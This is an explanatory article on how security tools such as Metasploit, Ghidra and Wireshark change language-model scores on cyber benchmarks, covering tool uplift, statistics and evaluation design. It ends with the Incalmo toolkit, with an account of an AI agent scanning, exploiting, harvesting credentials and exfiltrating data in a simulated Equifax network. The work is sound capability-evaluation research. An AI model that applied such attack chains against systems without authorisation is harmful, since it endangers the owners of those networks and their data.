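# Language models with security tools: how Metasploit, Wireshark and Ghidra change measured cyber capability

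## Security tools and how a language model uses them

Penetration testing is the practice of attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Human testers do most of this work with software tools, many of them free, that scan networks, try known attacks, decode traffic and take programs apart. Researchers now give the same tools to large language models and measure what the models can do with them. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed the systems built for this purpose in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* and ran 15 of them on the same set of tasks.

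A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it has to run as an agent, in a loop where it issues actions, sees the results and decides what to do next. The software around the model, called the scaffold, holds its instructions, memory, tool connections and stopping rules. Any test of an agent also fixes a tool condition, which is the exact set of tools the model has and the form in which it has them. The most basic common condition is a plain shell, a command line with whatever standard programs are on the machine. Much of the research is about tool uplift, the change in a model's score when only its tool condition changes. Tool uplift is hard to interpret without knowing what the tools do for the people who normally use them.

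### Metasploit, Wireshark, Ghidra and Kali Linux

Metasploit is a library of ready-made attacks and a program for running them. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw in a particular piece of software. *Getting Started with Metasploit*, from Rapid7, the company behind the product, describes its core as an open-source platform that provides current exploit code for a range of applications and operating systems, with new modules added weekly. A module is a self-contained piece of code for one job, such as exploiting a target, scanning it, or doing the work that follows a break-in. A successful exploit launches a payload, which Rapid7 defines as the code that runs on the compromised system and determines what the tester can do there, for example by opening a command line.

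Metasploit's catalogue of modules matters about as much as its code. Entries on Rapid7's *The Modules Page* give the operating systems a module targets, the original disclosure date, a ranking and any CVE identifier, which is the public serial number of a disclosed vulnerability. Rapid7 explains that users can search by that number. A tester who knows which CVE affects a server can therefore look up the matching module and fill in its settings without understanding the flaw in detail.

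Wireshark is much more passive. Computers exchange data in packets, small blocks of bytes laid out according to a protocol, and Wireshark records these packets and decodes them field by field. *Chapter 1. Introduction*, the opening of the official Wireshark guide, compares the program to an electrician's voltmeter. Network administrators use it to trace faults, security engineers to examine security problems, and developers to debug their own protocols. Wireshark sends nothing onto the network except name lookups, which the user can switch off, and it doesn't alert the user to unusual traffic. An agent can use it to examine the data two machines exchanged, but not to break into a system.

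The Research Directorate of the US National Security Agency developed Ghidra to study machine code, which a compiler produces from the source code that programmers write. A processor can run machine code, but people can read it only with great effort. With commercial or malicious software, it is often all an analyst has. The *Ghidra* documentation lists disassembly, debugging, emulation and scripting among the tool's functions. The most important function for language models is the decompiler, which turns machine code back into something that looks like the C programming language.

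Decompilation is partly guesswork. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes the stages that decompilers such as Ghidra's follow. The decompiler first splits the bytes into instructions and lifts these into an intermediate language (Ghidra's is P-code). It then works out the possible order of the code blocks, traces how data moves between them, infers the variables' types, and arranges the result into loops and conditions before printing readable code. The decompiler has to reconstruct the variable types, function boundaries and control structures because compilation discards them, and deliberate obfuscation makes the reconstructions worse. Analysts still depend on the output to study malware, find vulnerabilities and write patches.

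People usually install these tools as a bundle, most often Kali Linux, a free operating system based on Debian Linux. Its developers say it includes several hundred tools, configurations and scripts and is tailored to experienced penetration testers. Its documentation assumes that the reader already knows Linux. Other counts are higher. For *KaliBench*, Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) collected official documentation for 2,372 Kali tools. Many tests of language models run the agent inside a Kali system, but "access to a shell" can mean access to hundreds of security tools or to almost none, depending on the machine.

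### The agent loop

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a benchmark of security puzzles, wrote the loop down as three operations that repeat at every time step $t$:

- Act: $r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$. The model reads its memory $m_t$ and writes a response $r_t$, which contains an action $a_t$.
- Execute: $s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$. The scaffold runs the action in the environment, whose state changes from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, and collects the output as an observation $o_t$.
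- Update: $m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$. The scaffold adds the response and the observation to the memory for the next step.

Suppose somebody gives an agent a small compiled program and asks what the function at a particular address does. The agent's memory starts with the question and a description of the available tools. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning, then an action to list the program's functions in Ghidra. The scaffold extracts the action from the text, runs Ghidra and adds the list to the memory. The list is little more than addresses because the original function names are gone. The model then requests the decompiled code of the function at the address in the question.

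Ghidra returns twenty lines that resemble C, in which a loop reads a file one byte at a time, mixes each byte into a running total and returns the total. The model hypothesizes that the function computes a checksum (a number that reveals accidental changes to a file). It could answer immediately, but a better agent first runs the function on a short input and compares the result with a value it has worked out separately. If the two match, it submits its answer and the agent's loop ends. The model never reads machine code. It chooses what to request and interprets the text it receives, while Ghidra translates the machine code and the scaffold runs the commands.

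The scaffold affects the outcome even in an example this small. Zhang and colleagues' agent kept only the initial prompt and the last three responses and observations in memory. The list of functions would have dropped out of memory a few steps later, and the model would have had to retrieve it again or continue without it. A run also stops at a maximum number of steps, even if the model is close to an answer.

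### Shell commands, typed function calls and MCP

The action in the loop can take several forms. With shell access, the model writes the commands that a person would type. This is the most flexible form because the model can use every installed program and also write and run its own scripts. However, each program has its own option names and argument order, and one misspelt option can invalidate the whole command.

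Li and colleagues tested how often models write the correct command by giving them a request in plain English and comparing the result with a verified reference. The test has three settings. In the hardest, the model sees only the request. In the second, it also gets 20 candidate tool names that include the right one, and in the third it gets the documentation for those tools as well. In the hardest setting, none of the open-weight models they tested (models whose parameters anyone can download) produced the exact command more than 42% of the time. The models had less trouble choosing the tool than constructing its arguments. While building the test, the researchers also had a strong model generate commands from official documentation, and over half of those commands contained invented or misspelt options.

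These figures probably understate how useful shell access is to an agent. The test allows one attempt and requires every argument to match, whereas an agent in a loop gets the error message and can try again. Syntax errors still use up some of the agent's limited steps.

With typed function calls, the model has to write much less command syntax. The developer describes each tool to the model as a named function with specified parameters, such as "decompile", which takes a program and an address. The model fills in the values, and ordinary code turns them into the real command. This approach limits how many tools can be covered, because somebody has to write each description and each one takes up part of the text that the model can read at once. Li and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to describe hundreds of Kali tools this way.

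The third form is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic for offering a program's functions to a language model as callable tools. Peng and colleagues describe its difference from plain function calling as architectural. Function calling ties a tool's implementation closely to the agent that calls it, while MCP puts the tool in a separate server that any compatible agent can connect to. This makes tools easier to share and access easier to restrict. A system called PTFusion, for example, places its reconnaissance and attack tools on separate MCP servers so that the agent assigned to one stage cannot reach the tools of the other. To the model, however, an MCP tool looks much like a typed function. A tool condition described only as "with MCP" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which functions the server offers and how much work each of them does.

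A function may wrap a single command, or carry out a whole procedure and try alternatives when the first approach fails. CHECKMATE, another system in the survey by Peng and colleagues, packages many Metasploit modules as templates with stated preconditions and effects, so the model supplies only the key parameters. An execution layer is similar software that converts a high-level request into low-level steps. Incalmo is a research system built around one.

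### Graphical programs without the graphics

People normally use Wireshark and Ghidra through windows and menus, which suit a language model poorly. To operate a graphical program, an agent needs a model that interprets images and a way to click and type. Peng and colleagues cite HackWorld, in which a model operates security tools on a Kali desktop using screenshots and a structured description of what is on the screen. Some web applications can hardly be tested without a graphical interface. For most other work, using one adds a chance that the model will misread the screen or miss a button, when the program could have printed the same information as text.

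Wireshark and Ghidra both have text versions, which were written for people's convenience long before agents needed them. Wireshark's *tshark* is a terminal program for use when an interactive interface is unnecessary or unavailable. According to the *tshark(1)* manual page, it captures packets from a live network or reads them from a saved file. Ghidra has a "headless" analyzer, which runs without a graphical interface. The Ghidra manual lists three uses for it: creating and filling projects, analysing programs, and running scripts that need no window. It is meant for repetitive jobs such as processing a whole directory of files, and it handles an agent's requests in much the same way.

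Metasploit already has a text console, but its session must stay open while the user reads the output and decides what to type next, which is why Peng and colleagues class it as an interactive tool. A scaffold that starts a new shell for every command loses that session each time, so some scaffolds provide a persistent terminal. When Zhang and colleagues tried one in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with it than with simple commands, but GPT-4o did worse.

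### What a tool can contribute

"The model had tools" can refer to at least four kinds of help, and how much credit the model deserves for a score depends on the kind.

The simplest help a security tool can give a model is stored knowledge. An exploit library contains finished code written by people who understood the flaws it targets. In Peng and colleagues' tasks involving publicly known vulnerabilities, about 57% of runs linked the target to the right CVE but then failed to build a working attack. A model with a suitable Metasploit module could skip building the attack. Its success would show that it can identify software and use a catalogue, which is a different skill from writing an exploit.

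A decompiler turns machine code into something closer to source code, which a language model can reason about more easily because its training data contains far more source code than raw instructions. Everything in the decompiled code was either already in the machine code or inferred by the decompiler. Wireshark helps in the same way by turning a stream of bytes into named fields. The model still has to work out what the code or traffic means, and it inherits any mistake in the tool's output, such as a wrongly inferred type.

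Tools can also make execution more reliable. A model with a sound plan may still fail because it misspells an option, lets a session close or misjudges how long a program takes. A tool that handles these details doesn't change the plan, but it makes the model more likely to carry it out. The survey's example is PentestGPT-v2, which encodes common expert procedures as fixed routines that switch to an alternative when the preferred tool fails.

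Memory is easy to overlook because it is often part of the scaffold. A password found early in an attack may become useful only dozens of steps later, after many pages of output have pushed it out of the model's context. Some systems instruct the model to write a note as soon as it finds a credential, while PTFusion keeps a graph of the hosts, ports and vulnerabilities discovered so far. Ghidra saves its analysis in a project that later steps can reopen. The common alternative is to compress output, which loses information. One system that Peng and colleagues describe keeps only the first and last 3,000 characters of any output longer than 30,000 characters.

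A single tool can contribute in several of these ways at once. Metasploit both contains knowledge of exploits and runs them, so an experiment that only adds Metasploit cannot show whether the knowledge or the execution helped.

### The main types of task

Most of the published scores come from capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security puzzles that the player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. The format comes from human competitions and is easy to score because the flag is either right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues took 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions, covering cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. They graded each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. To measure partial progress, they also split each task into subtasks, such as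 identifying the file that contains the account credentials, and gave partial credit. A CTF usually tests one skill in a self-contained setting, so its score is limited evidence of how a model would perform in a long attack on a real organisation.

In a second type of task, the agent has to reproduce a known vulnerability by successfully attacking software that has it. The available tools change this task more than any other. In a plain shell, the agent must turn a description of the vulnerability into working code, but if it has an exploit library that covers the vulnerability, it only has to find the right entry and configure it.

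Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does or what input it will accept, which doesn't require attacking anything. It is both a CTF category and a real job, for instance in malware analysis, and decompilers matter most here. The checksum example above is a very easy case.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the agent attempts a multi-step attack. It has to find the machines, break into one, collect passwords or other means of access there, and use them to move to the next. Peng and colleagues distinguish these multi-host networks from single-host tests, in which the agent takes one machine from first scan to full control. All four kinds of help apply on a range, and making an early error or losing a password it has found can prevent the agent from completing any later step.

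## What a score with tools measures

An agent's score, $S(m, T, b)$, depends on the model $m$, the available tools $T$ and the budget $b$. The budget limits the steps, hours or tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) that one attempt can use. $S$ is usually the percentage of tasks the agent solves. If two published scores come from different models with different tools or budgets, comparing them can't show which model is better.

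### Tool uplift and the interaction effect

In this notation, tool uplift is a difference at a fixed budget:

$$U(m) = S(m, T_1, b) - S(m, T_0, b)$$

$T_0$ is the reference condition, often a plain shell, and $T_1$ is the same condition with the tool added. Uplift can be negative, because the tool's output may fill the model's context window, or the model may use the tool instead of an approach that would have worked.

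The interaction effect compares the uplift of two models:

$$I = U(m_{\text{strong}}) - U(m_{\text{weak}})$$

A negative value means that the tool added more to the weaker model. This suggests that the tool substitutes for model skill by doing work the stronger model can already do for itself. A positive value suggests a complement, a tool that takes skill to use and so adds more to the stronger model. In reverse engineering, for example, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) found that richer code helped open-weight models substantially but made no detectable difference to the leading commercial ones, which is the pattern expected of a substitute.

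Complements are harder to demonstrate. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) describes CHECKMATE, which combines a conventional planning program with a language-model agent. It improved on the success rate of Claude Code, a strong general-purpose agent, by over 20%. This is a large gain, but the planner is a complement only if it adds less to a weaker model, which the comparison with Claude Code doesn't measure.

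In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated interaction effects from the public results of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair 500 real software faults. They compared scaffolds instead of tools, but the calculation is the same. The scaffold epam-ai-run solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more when both used Claude Sonnet 4. If the newer model counts as the stronger one, the interaction effect is −44 tasks, or about −9 percentage points. Six of the nine interactions they tested remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and in some pairs the better scaffold for one model was the worse one for another. Different teams built these agents with different amounts of effort, so the results can't show what caused the differences.

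### Scale, floors and ceilings

The sign of an interaction effect can depend on the scale. In an invented example, a tool raises a weaker model's success rate from 10% to 25% and a stronger model's from 80% to 95%. Both gain 15 percentage points. The weaker model gains more when measured by the ratio of success rates (2.5 versus about 1.2), but the stronger model gains more when measured by the ratio of odds (4.75 versus 3).

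| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 10% | 80% |
| With the tool | 25% | 95% |
| Rise in percentage points | 15 | 15 |
| Success rate multiplied by | 2.5 | 1.19 |
| Odds of success multiplied by | 3 | 4.75 |
| Share of failures removed | 17% | 75% |

In percentage points, the tool helped both models equally, so there is no interaction. By the ratio of success rates, it helped the weaker model more. By the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, it helped the stronger model more. The weaker model's odds tripled, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 3, while the stronger model's rose nearly fivefold, from 4 to 1 up to 19 to 1.

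Percentage points are the natural scale for measuring how many more tasks an agent will solve. Odds are often better for comparing models at very different levels, because a model at 95% can gain at most five points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses log odds because cruder approximations are especially misleading near 0% and 100%.

The choice of scale matters for real results too. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five penetration-testing agents on 104 web security tasks. The agents solved between 27% and 39% of the tasks with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with the newer GPT-5. The researchers divided the gap between the best and worst agents by the lowest score, and on that scale it fell by about half, from 44% to 22.5%. The gap fell by only a quarter in percentage points, from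 12 to 9, and by about a third in log-odds.

A ceiling effect occurs when a model solves the tasks with or without the tool, and a floor effect when it fails them either way. Both hide uplift, and both can produce a false interaction. If the stronger model already solves 95% of the tasks in a plain shell, its uplift can't exceed 5 points, so a tool that adds 10 points to the weaker model will look like a substitute, however much it might help the stronger model on harder tasks. If the tasks are very hard, the weaker model may stay near zero even when the tool helps it, and the tool will look like a complement. Switching to odds doesn't solve the problem for scores of exactly 0% or 100%, where the odds are zero or infinite.

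Agents now often reach the ceiling of cyber tests. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. An average score doesn't show how many tasks still distinguish the agents. Liu and colleagues found that the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 of its 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could help compare them. In a tool experiment, a task with the same outcome with and without the tools likewise adds nothing to the measured uplift.

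### Margins of error and repeated attempts

Many cyber benchmarks have only a few dozen tasks, which makes moderate uplifts hard to detect. With 40 independent tasks in each condition, the invented rise from 10% to 25% has a 95% margin of error of about ±16 points:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{40} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{40}} \approx 0.16$$

A true uplift of zero is therefore still possible. Interaction effects are even less certain because each is the difference between two uncertain differences. With 40 tasks in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the interaction effect in the table is about ±22 points. Reducing it to ±10 would take nearly 190 tasks per group.

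Comparing results task by task, with the same tasks in every condition, often narrows the margin of error. Suppose the weaker model solves 4 of 40 tasks in a plain shell and 10 with the tool, a gain of 15 points. If the 10 include the original 4, the margin of error on that gain is about ±11 points. If the model solved 10 new tasks and lost the original 4, the margin is about ±18 points, and the tool has also done some harm that the totals don't show.

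Agents also vary from one run to the next, so a single run per task mixes luck with ability. Repeated runs reduce this problem but don't show how the agent would do on other tasks, so five runs on each of 40 tasks are not equivalent to one run on each of 200. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, recommends a type of statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each task and separates the sources of variation. In many of the cases NIST examined, across 22 language models and three general benchmarks, this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

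Some researchers use repeated runs differently and count a task as solved if any run succeeds. This at-least-once score, often written pass@k for $k$ attempts, can be far higher than the success rate of one attempt. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a 20% chance per attempt becomes 67% over five attempts. The result also depends on how success is spread across tasks. An agent that always solves one task in five and never solves the others has the same 20% average, but its at-least-once score stays at 20% however often it tries.

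At-least-once scoring can create a ceiling effect of its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on every task a tool raises a weaker model's chance of success per attempt from 20% to 40% and a stronger model's from 60% to 80%. The uplift is 20 points for both. Over five attempts, the weaker model's chance of at least one success rises from 67% to 92%, and the stronger model's from 99% to almost 100%. The interaction effect changes from zero to about −24 points, so the scoring rule alone makes the tool look like a substitute.

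### When the tool already contains the exploit

Exploit libraries raise a problem that better statistics can't fix. If the tool contains the exploit, it is unclear what the model contributed. The sceptical argument goes like this:

1. A model with an exploit library breaks into a server that it can't break into from a plain shell.
2. The library contains a finished exploit for the flaw in that server.
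3. The model didn't write the exploit that it took from the library.
4. The success is therefore no evidence that the model can write such an exploit.
5. The model therefore contributed nothing.

The argument is convincing about writing exploits, but it shows that the model contributed nothing only if the library was enough on its own. The attack also required finding the server, choosing and configuring the module, and recognising whether it had worked. A short script could do all this on an easy target, but these steps may be most of the difficulty on a large network.

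Researchers can test whether the model contributes to a score with tools by replacing it with a fixed script that identifies the target's software and tries every matching Metasploit module. If the script does as well as the model, the test gives no evidence that the model contributed. If the script fails on tasks where the model succeeds, the tool alone was not enough to complete them.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, made this comparison for a benchmark about collecting trade data. Kimi and Claude, from different companies, each scored 97.5, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, which left the model little to decide. The scoring was also faulty, since it rewarded well-formatted answers even when the data was invented. The researchers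 then had the models make these decisions and checked the answers against the correct data. Eight models that had scored almost the same now ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. The tools, three functions offered over MCP, were the same in both versions.

Those researchers also propose a condition for interpreting a score. The scaffold must leave the model to make the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure. A test of exploit writing fails this condition for every flaw that the agent's exploit library covers. To fix this, testers can either remove the relevant modules or keep them and describe the score as the performance of the model and library together.

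Even with a script for comparison, there may be no unique way to divide the credit between the model and the tool. Suppose the script solves 20% of the tasks, the model in a plain shell solves 10%, and the model with the tool solves 70%. Adding the tool to the model raises the score by 60 points, and adding the model to the tool raises it by 50, so the two gains total 110 points, more than the full score of 70. One convention averages each one's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added, which gives the model 30 points and the tool 40, but no experiment could show that this division is correct. It is clearer to report the measured differences between conditions.

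### The factorial design

A factorial experiment runs every combination of the factors under study. For a single tool and two models, it needs five sets of runs:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No model | (nothing to run) | A fixed script operates the tool |
| Weaker model | Plain shell | Plain shell and tool |
| Stronger model | Plain shell | Plain shell and tool |

The difference across a row is a model's tool uplift, and the difference between the two models' uplifts is the interaction effect. Comparing scores down the right-hand column shows how much each model adds to the tool. In the earlier invented example, the weaker model reached 25% with the tool, an uplift of 15 points. If a script also reached 25%, that uplift would still be real, but the model would have added nothing to what the tool could do without it.

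Researchers have recently begun to run such grids for complete scaffolds. *When Agents Fail* (2026) pairs four models with four scaffolds on most of its benchmarks, runs each pair on the same tasks four times, and varies one component at a time. *MedicalHarness* (2026) keeps the tasks, model version, serving software, context window size and deadline fixed when the scaffold changes. But it runs each scaffold as released, so prompts, tool formats and retry rules all change together. A measurement of tool uplift has to hold those fixed too.

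*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 combinations of model and scaffold, but it counts only one run per task, and the tools and budgets don't fully match. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that the differences between combinations therefore can't isolate the effect of any single component.

It is hard to give models with and without tools equal budgets. A decompiled function takes up less text than the same function in raw instructions, so a model with a decompiler can read more of a program for the same number of tokens. Part of its uplift may come simply from this saving. If a tool calls another language model, the tokens that model uses should also count towards the budget. Equal step limits can be uneven too, because one call to an execution layer may do the work of twenty shell commands.

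Giving every model the same token limit can still favour one model over another. AISI reran a set of cyber tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens and found that both older and newer models improved substantially, but the newer ones made better use of the extra tokens. According to The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, and millions on a one-hour task. A tight limit therefore prevents agents from finishing the hardest tasks, and a tool that saves tokens will appear to add an ability when it may only have helped the agent finish within the limit. Testing at several budgets shows whether the uplift disappears when the agent has more tokens.

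Adding tasks doesn't make up for a lack of tool conditions. Hardy and colleagues derived the highest reliability that a model ranking can reach with unlimited tasks:

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from interactions between models and scaffolds, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds tested. A reliability of 1 means the ranking has no error. If the interaction variance is half the model variance (an invented ratio), reliability can't exceed 0.67 with one scaffold or 0.89 with four. In the analysed benchmarks, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. The formula is about scaffolds, but it should also apply to tool conditions if models differ in how much a tool helps them.

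To measure what an exploit library's stored exploits contribute, testers can add another condition that keeps the library but removes the modules for the flaws in the test. Any drop in uplift comes from the missing exploits, and any uplift that remains comes from the library's other functions, such as scanning or managing a connection to the target.

### Fair comparison and possible misuse

The right tool condition depends on the purpose of the test. To compare models fairly, testers must give every model the same tools, instructions and budget. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept two ways of doing this. Testers can use one disclosed scaffold for every model, which gives a clear ranking that holds only for that scaffold, or vary the scaffold systematically and report how often the ranking changes.

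To estimate what a capable misuser could achieve, a tester has to find the set-up under which the model performs best, which is called elicitation. An attacker will choose whichever tools and instructions suit the model, and has no reason to handicap a strong one for the sake of fairness. A low score after weak elicitation is therefore little evidence of how dangerous the model is. AISI gives avoiding underestimates as a main reason for working on elicitation, but says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

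Someone comparing models' ability to write exploits should exclude any exploit that comes with the tool, but someone assessing misuse should keep it, because Metasploit is openly available and an attacker won't care who wrote the code. The risk depends on how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do with the tool, so a person who has the tool but not the model is a better baseline than a script. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, distinguishes models that speed up capable attackers from models that allow new people to attack. It notes that users must understand and adapt conventional attack frameworks, which a model might help them do. A model that can only operate Metasploit could therefore help a novice a great deal but an expert hardly at all.

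Trying several set-ups and reporting the best score inflates the result. Suppose ten set-ups all have a true success rate of 50%. On 40 tasks, the luckiest of them will score about 62% on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the set-up on one group of tasks and reporting the score from another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from ten jurisdictions, recommends this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, and says that failing to separate them is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guidance is mainly for simpler tests than agent tasks, though it says that many of the practices carry over. On a 40-task benchmark, the split would leave only 8 to 12 tasks for the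 final score.

At-least-once scores are mostly useful for assessing misuse risk, because an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed needs only one success. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the success rate of a single attempt is the better estimate.

### Is a model without tools an artificial object?

Even a plain shell is a set of tools, so one could object that the "unaided" model in these comparisons doesn't exist. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue similarly that a model sees only the part of the situation that the scaffold shows it and remembers only what the scaffold gives back. They observe that people read the same score as a fact about the model, about progress on the benchmark or about the whole agent, and they consider only the last reading well-defined.

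This is a good objection to the idea that a plain-shell score reveals a model's true ability. Tool uplift doesn't depend on that idea, because it compares two complete agents that somebody could build and use. But the objection does show that uplift only has meaning relative to its reference condition. For instance, Ghidra will add less on a machine that already has another decompiler, so two studies can report different uplifts for the same tool and model without either being wrong.

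Model ability can be defined more modestly as a model's average performance over many tool conditions. The usefulness of that average depends on how much the effect of the tools differs between models (the interaction), and the evidence on this varies. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmark rankings of complete agents were very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99, but the reliability of rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that on one coding benchmark, the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found much smaller interactions on safety tests, where the combination of model and scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the variation. Even there, changing the scaffold moved one model's result on one benchmark by 47.5 points, so a small average interaction does not rule out a large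 effect for a particular model and task.

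## Experiments that hand execution to Metasploit-style automation

Incalmo, a toolkit built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, lets a language model attack a whole network without writing an exploit or a shell command. It produced one of the largest published capability gains from a tool. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Sonnet 4 reached a critical asset in 37 of 40 simulated networks with the toolkit, and in only 3 with a shell and a carefully written prompt.

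The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but Incalmo supplies stored exploits, reliable execution and memory all at once, and its menu of tasks also shows the model the steps of an attack. The experiments that remove or replace one part at a time are therefore more informative than the main result.

### How Incalmo divides the work

Singer and colleagues use the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, as their example of an attack on a whole network. The attackers used ordinary techniques, but each step depended on the one before. They broke into two web servers through a flaw in Apache Struts, a web application framework, that had been public for two months. On one server they found plain-text passwords, which they used to get into the company's database servers and copy sensitive data from 48 databases.

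Existing agents did badly on simulated networks of this kind. The best one the researchers tried was a shell with instructions they wrote with a specialist from a leading model developer. On the two networks where they analysed its failures in detail, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and the network. It got the commands wrong in 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks.

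Errors at these rates compound. Suppose every task fails 6% of the time and the agent never retries. The chance of completing a chain of 5 tasks, and then of 20, is

$$0.94^{5} \approx 0.73 \qquad 0.94^{20} \approx 0.29$$

With a 41% failure rate, the chance of completing 5 tasks in a row is about 7%. Real agents can retry, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but a modest gain in reliability per step can become a very large gain over a whole attack. The prompted shell also kept the output of every command in its context. In one run it issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens, and a single command added over 30,000 characters of file paths.

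Incalmo separates planning from execution. The model plans, and it can ask for only five kinds of task:

| Task the model can request | What Incalmo's code then does |
|---|---|
| Scan | Runs standard scanning programs to find vulnerable services |
| Move to another machine | Looks for a matching exploit in its own library or Metasploit's, and runs it |
| Gain higher privileges | Does the same for flaws that give fuller control of a machine |
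| Find information | Searches common directories for important data and credentials |
| Copy data out | Finds the shortest route to the attacker's machine and sends the data along it |

Singer and colleagues call the code behind each task a "task agent", but in the main experiments it contains no language model, so "task program" is a clearer name. The model writes its requests as short Python functions, so it can loop over a list of machines and infect or search all of them in one go.

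Three services support the planner and the task programs. A database stores everything the attack has discovered so far, and the model can query it instead of keeping old output in its context. An attack graph maps which machines the attacker could reach next and through which weakness. A command server keeps control of machines the attacker has already entered. The prompted shell had no equivalent to this server, and often reran the original exploit each time it needed another command on a machine.

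In the Equifax simulation, Sonnet 4 began by requesting a scan of the external network. The scanning program found the web servers and identified their vulnerabilities. Sonnet 4 asked to infect one of them, which turned out to be a dead end, and then the other. It then requested a search of the second server, which found credentials for the databases. Sonnet 4 asked to infect the databases and copy out their contents. The copying program selected the route, moving the files to a web server and downloading them from there. Incalmo repeated the process until it had data from all 48 databases, which took 54 minutes.

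The model chose targets, ordered the steps and recovered from the dead end, none of which required knowledge of the flaw in Apache Struts.

### Results on MHBench

To test the toolkit, the researchers built MHBench, a set of 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten by hand, using published reports of real attacks and network layouts from earlier research, and generated the other thirty with an algorithm. The goal is to steal data files in ten of the 40 networks and to gain full control of particular machines in the rest. The networks' weaknesses include known software flaws and common mistakes such as passwords left in plain text.

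Each system had five attempts at each network, with a limit of 75 minutes per attempt. Singer and colleagues count a network as a success if at least one attempt reaches at least one critical asset, meaning a target file or machine. This is a lenient rule, since some networks contain dozens of assets. They also report stricter measures, all with Sonnet 4 as the model:

| Networks (out of 40) in which | Incalmo | Prompted shell |
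|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt reached an asset | 37 | 3 |
| All five attempts reached an asset | 28 | 0 |
| The attempts together obtained at least half of the assets | 21 | 0 |
| The attempts together obtained every asset | 9 | 0 |

On the lenient measure, the tool uplift is 85 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±12 points if the networks are treated as independent.

At-least-once scoring can distort an uplift, but the distortion here is small. Incalmo succeeded in every attempt on 28 networks, for 140 successes, and in one to four attempts on each of the other nine. It therefore succeeded in 149 to 176 of its 200 attempts, or roughly 75% to 88%. The prompted shell succeeded in 3 to 12, or at most 6%. The uplift for a single attempt is therefore at least 68 percentage points.

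Most of the failures were in planning. The three networks where Incalmo failed required scans both from outside and from a machine inside the network. The researchers concluded that the system did not understand that scans from different places can give different results. In other runs the model obtained one asset and stopped, although querying the attack graph would have revealed further paths.

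### A tool without a model

MHBench has only a partial version of the fixed-script baseline. The researchers ran Caldera, an open-source program from the research organisation MITRE that attacks networks automatically without a language model. Caldera has a library of over 1,000 actions and several strategies for choosing among them. On the ten networks where they tried it, even the most exhaustive strategy made little progress, and Caldera often attacked the Kali machine it was supposed to attack from.

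This is good evidence that a large library of attack actions isn't enough on these networks. It doesn't show that Incalmo needs a language model, because Caldera chooses from different actions and lacks Incalmo's task programs. The missing baseline is a script that runs those programs without a language model. It would scan every network it could reach, query the attack graph for possible paths, try each one, search every machine it entered and repeat the process from there. Incalmo already has most of the parts, including an attack graph that finds candidate paths by brute-force search and can recommend what to do next.

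A script of this kind might do well. It wouldn't stop after the first asset, and a programmer could easily make it scan again from each new machine. Until somebody runs one, nobody can tell how many of the 37 successes needed a language model. The differences between models don't settle this either, since they show that a poor planner can lose points, but a script might lose none.

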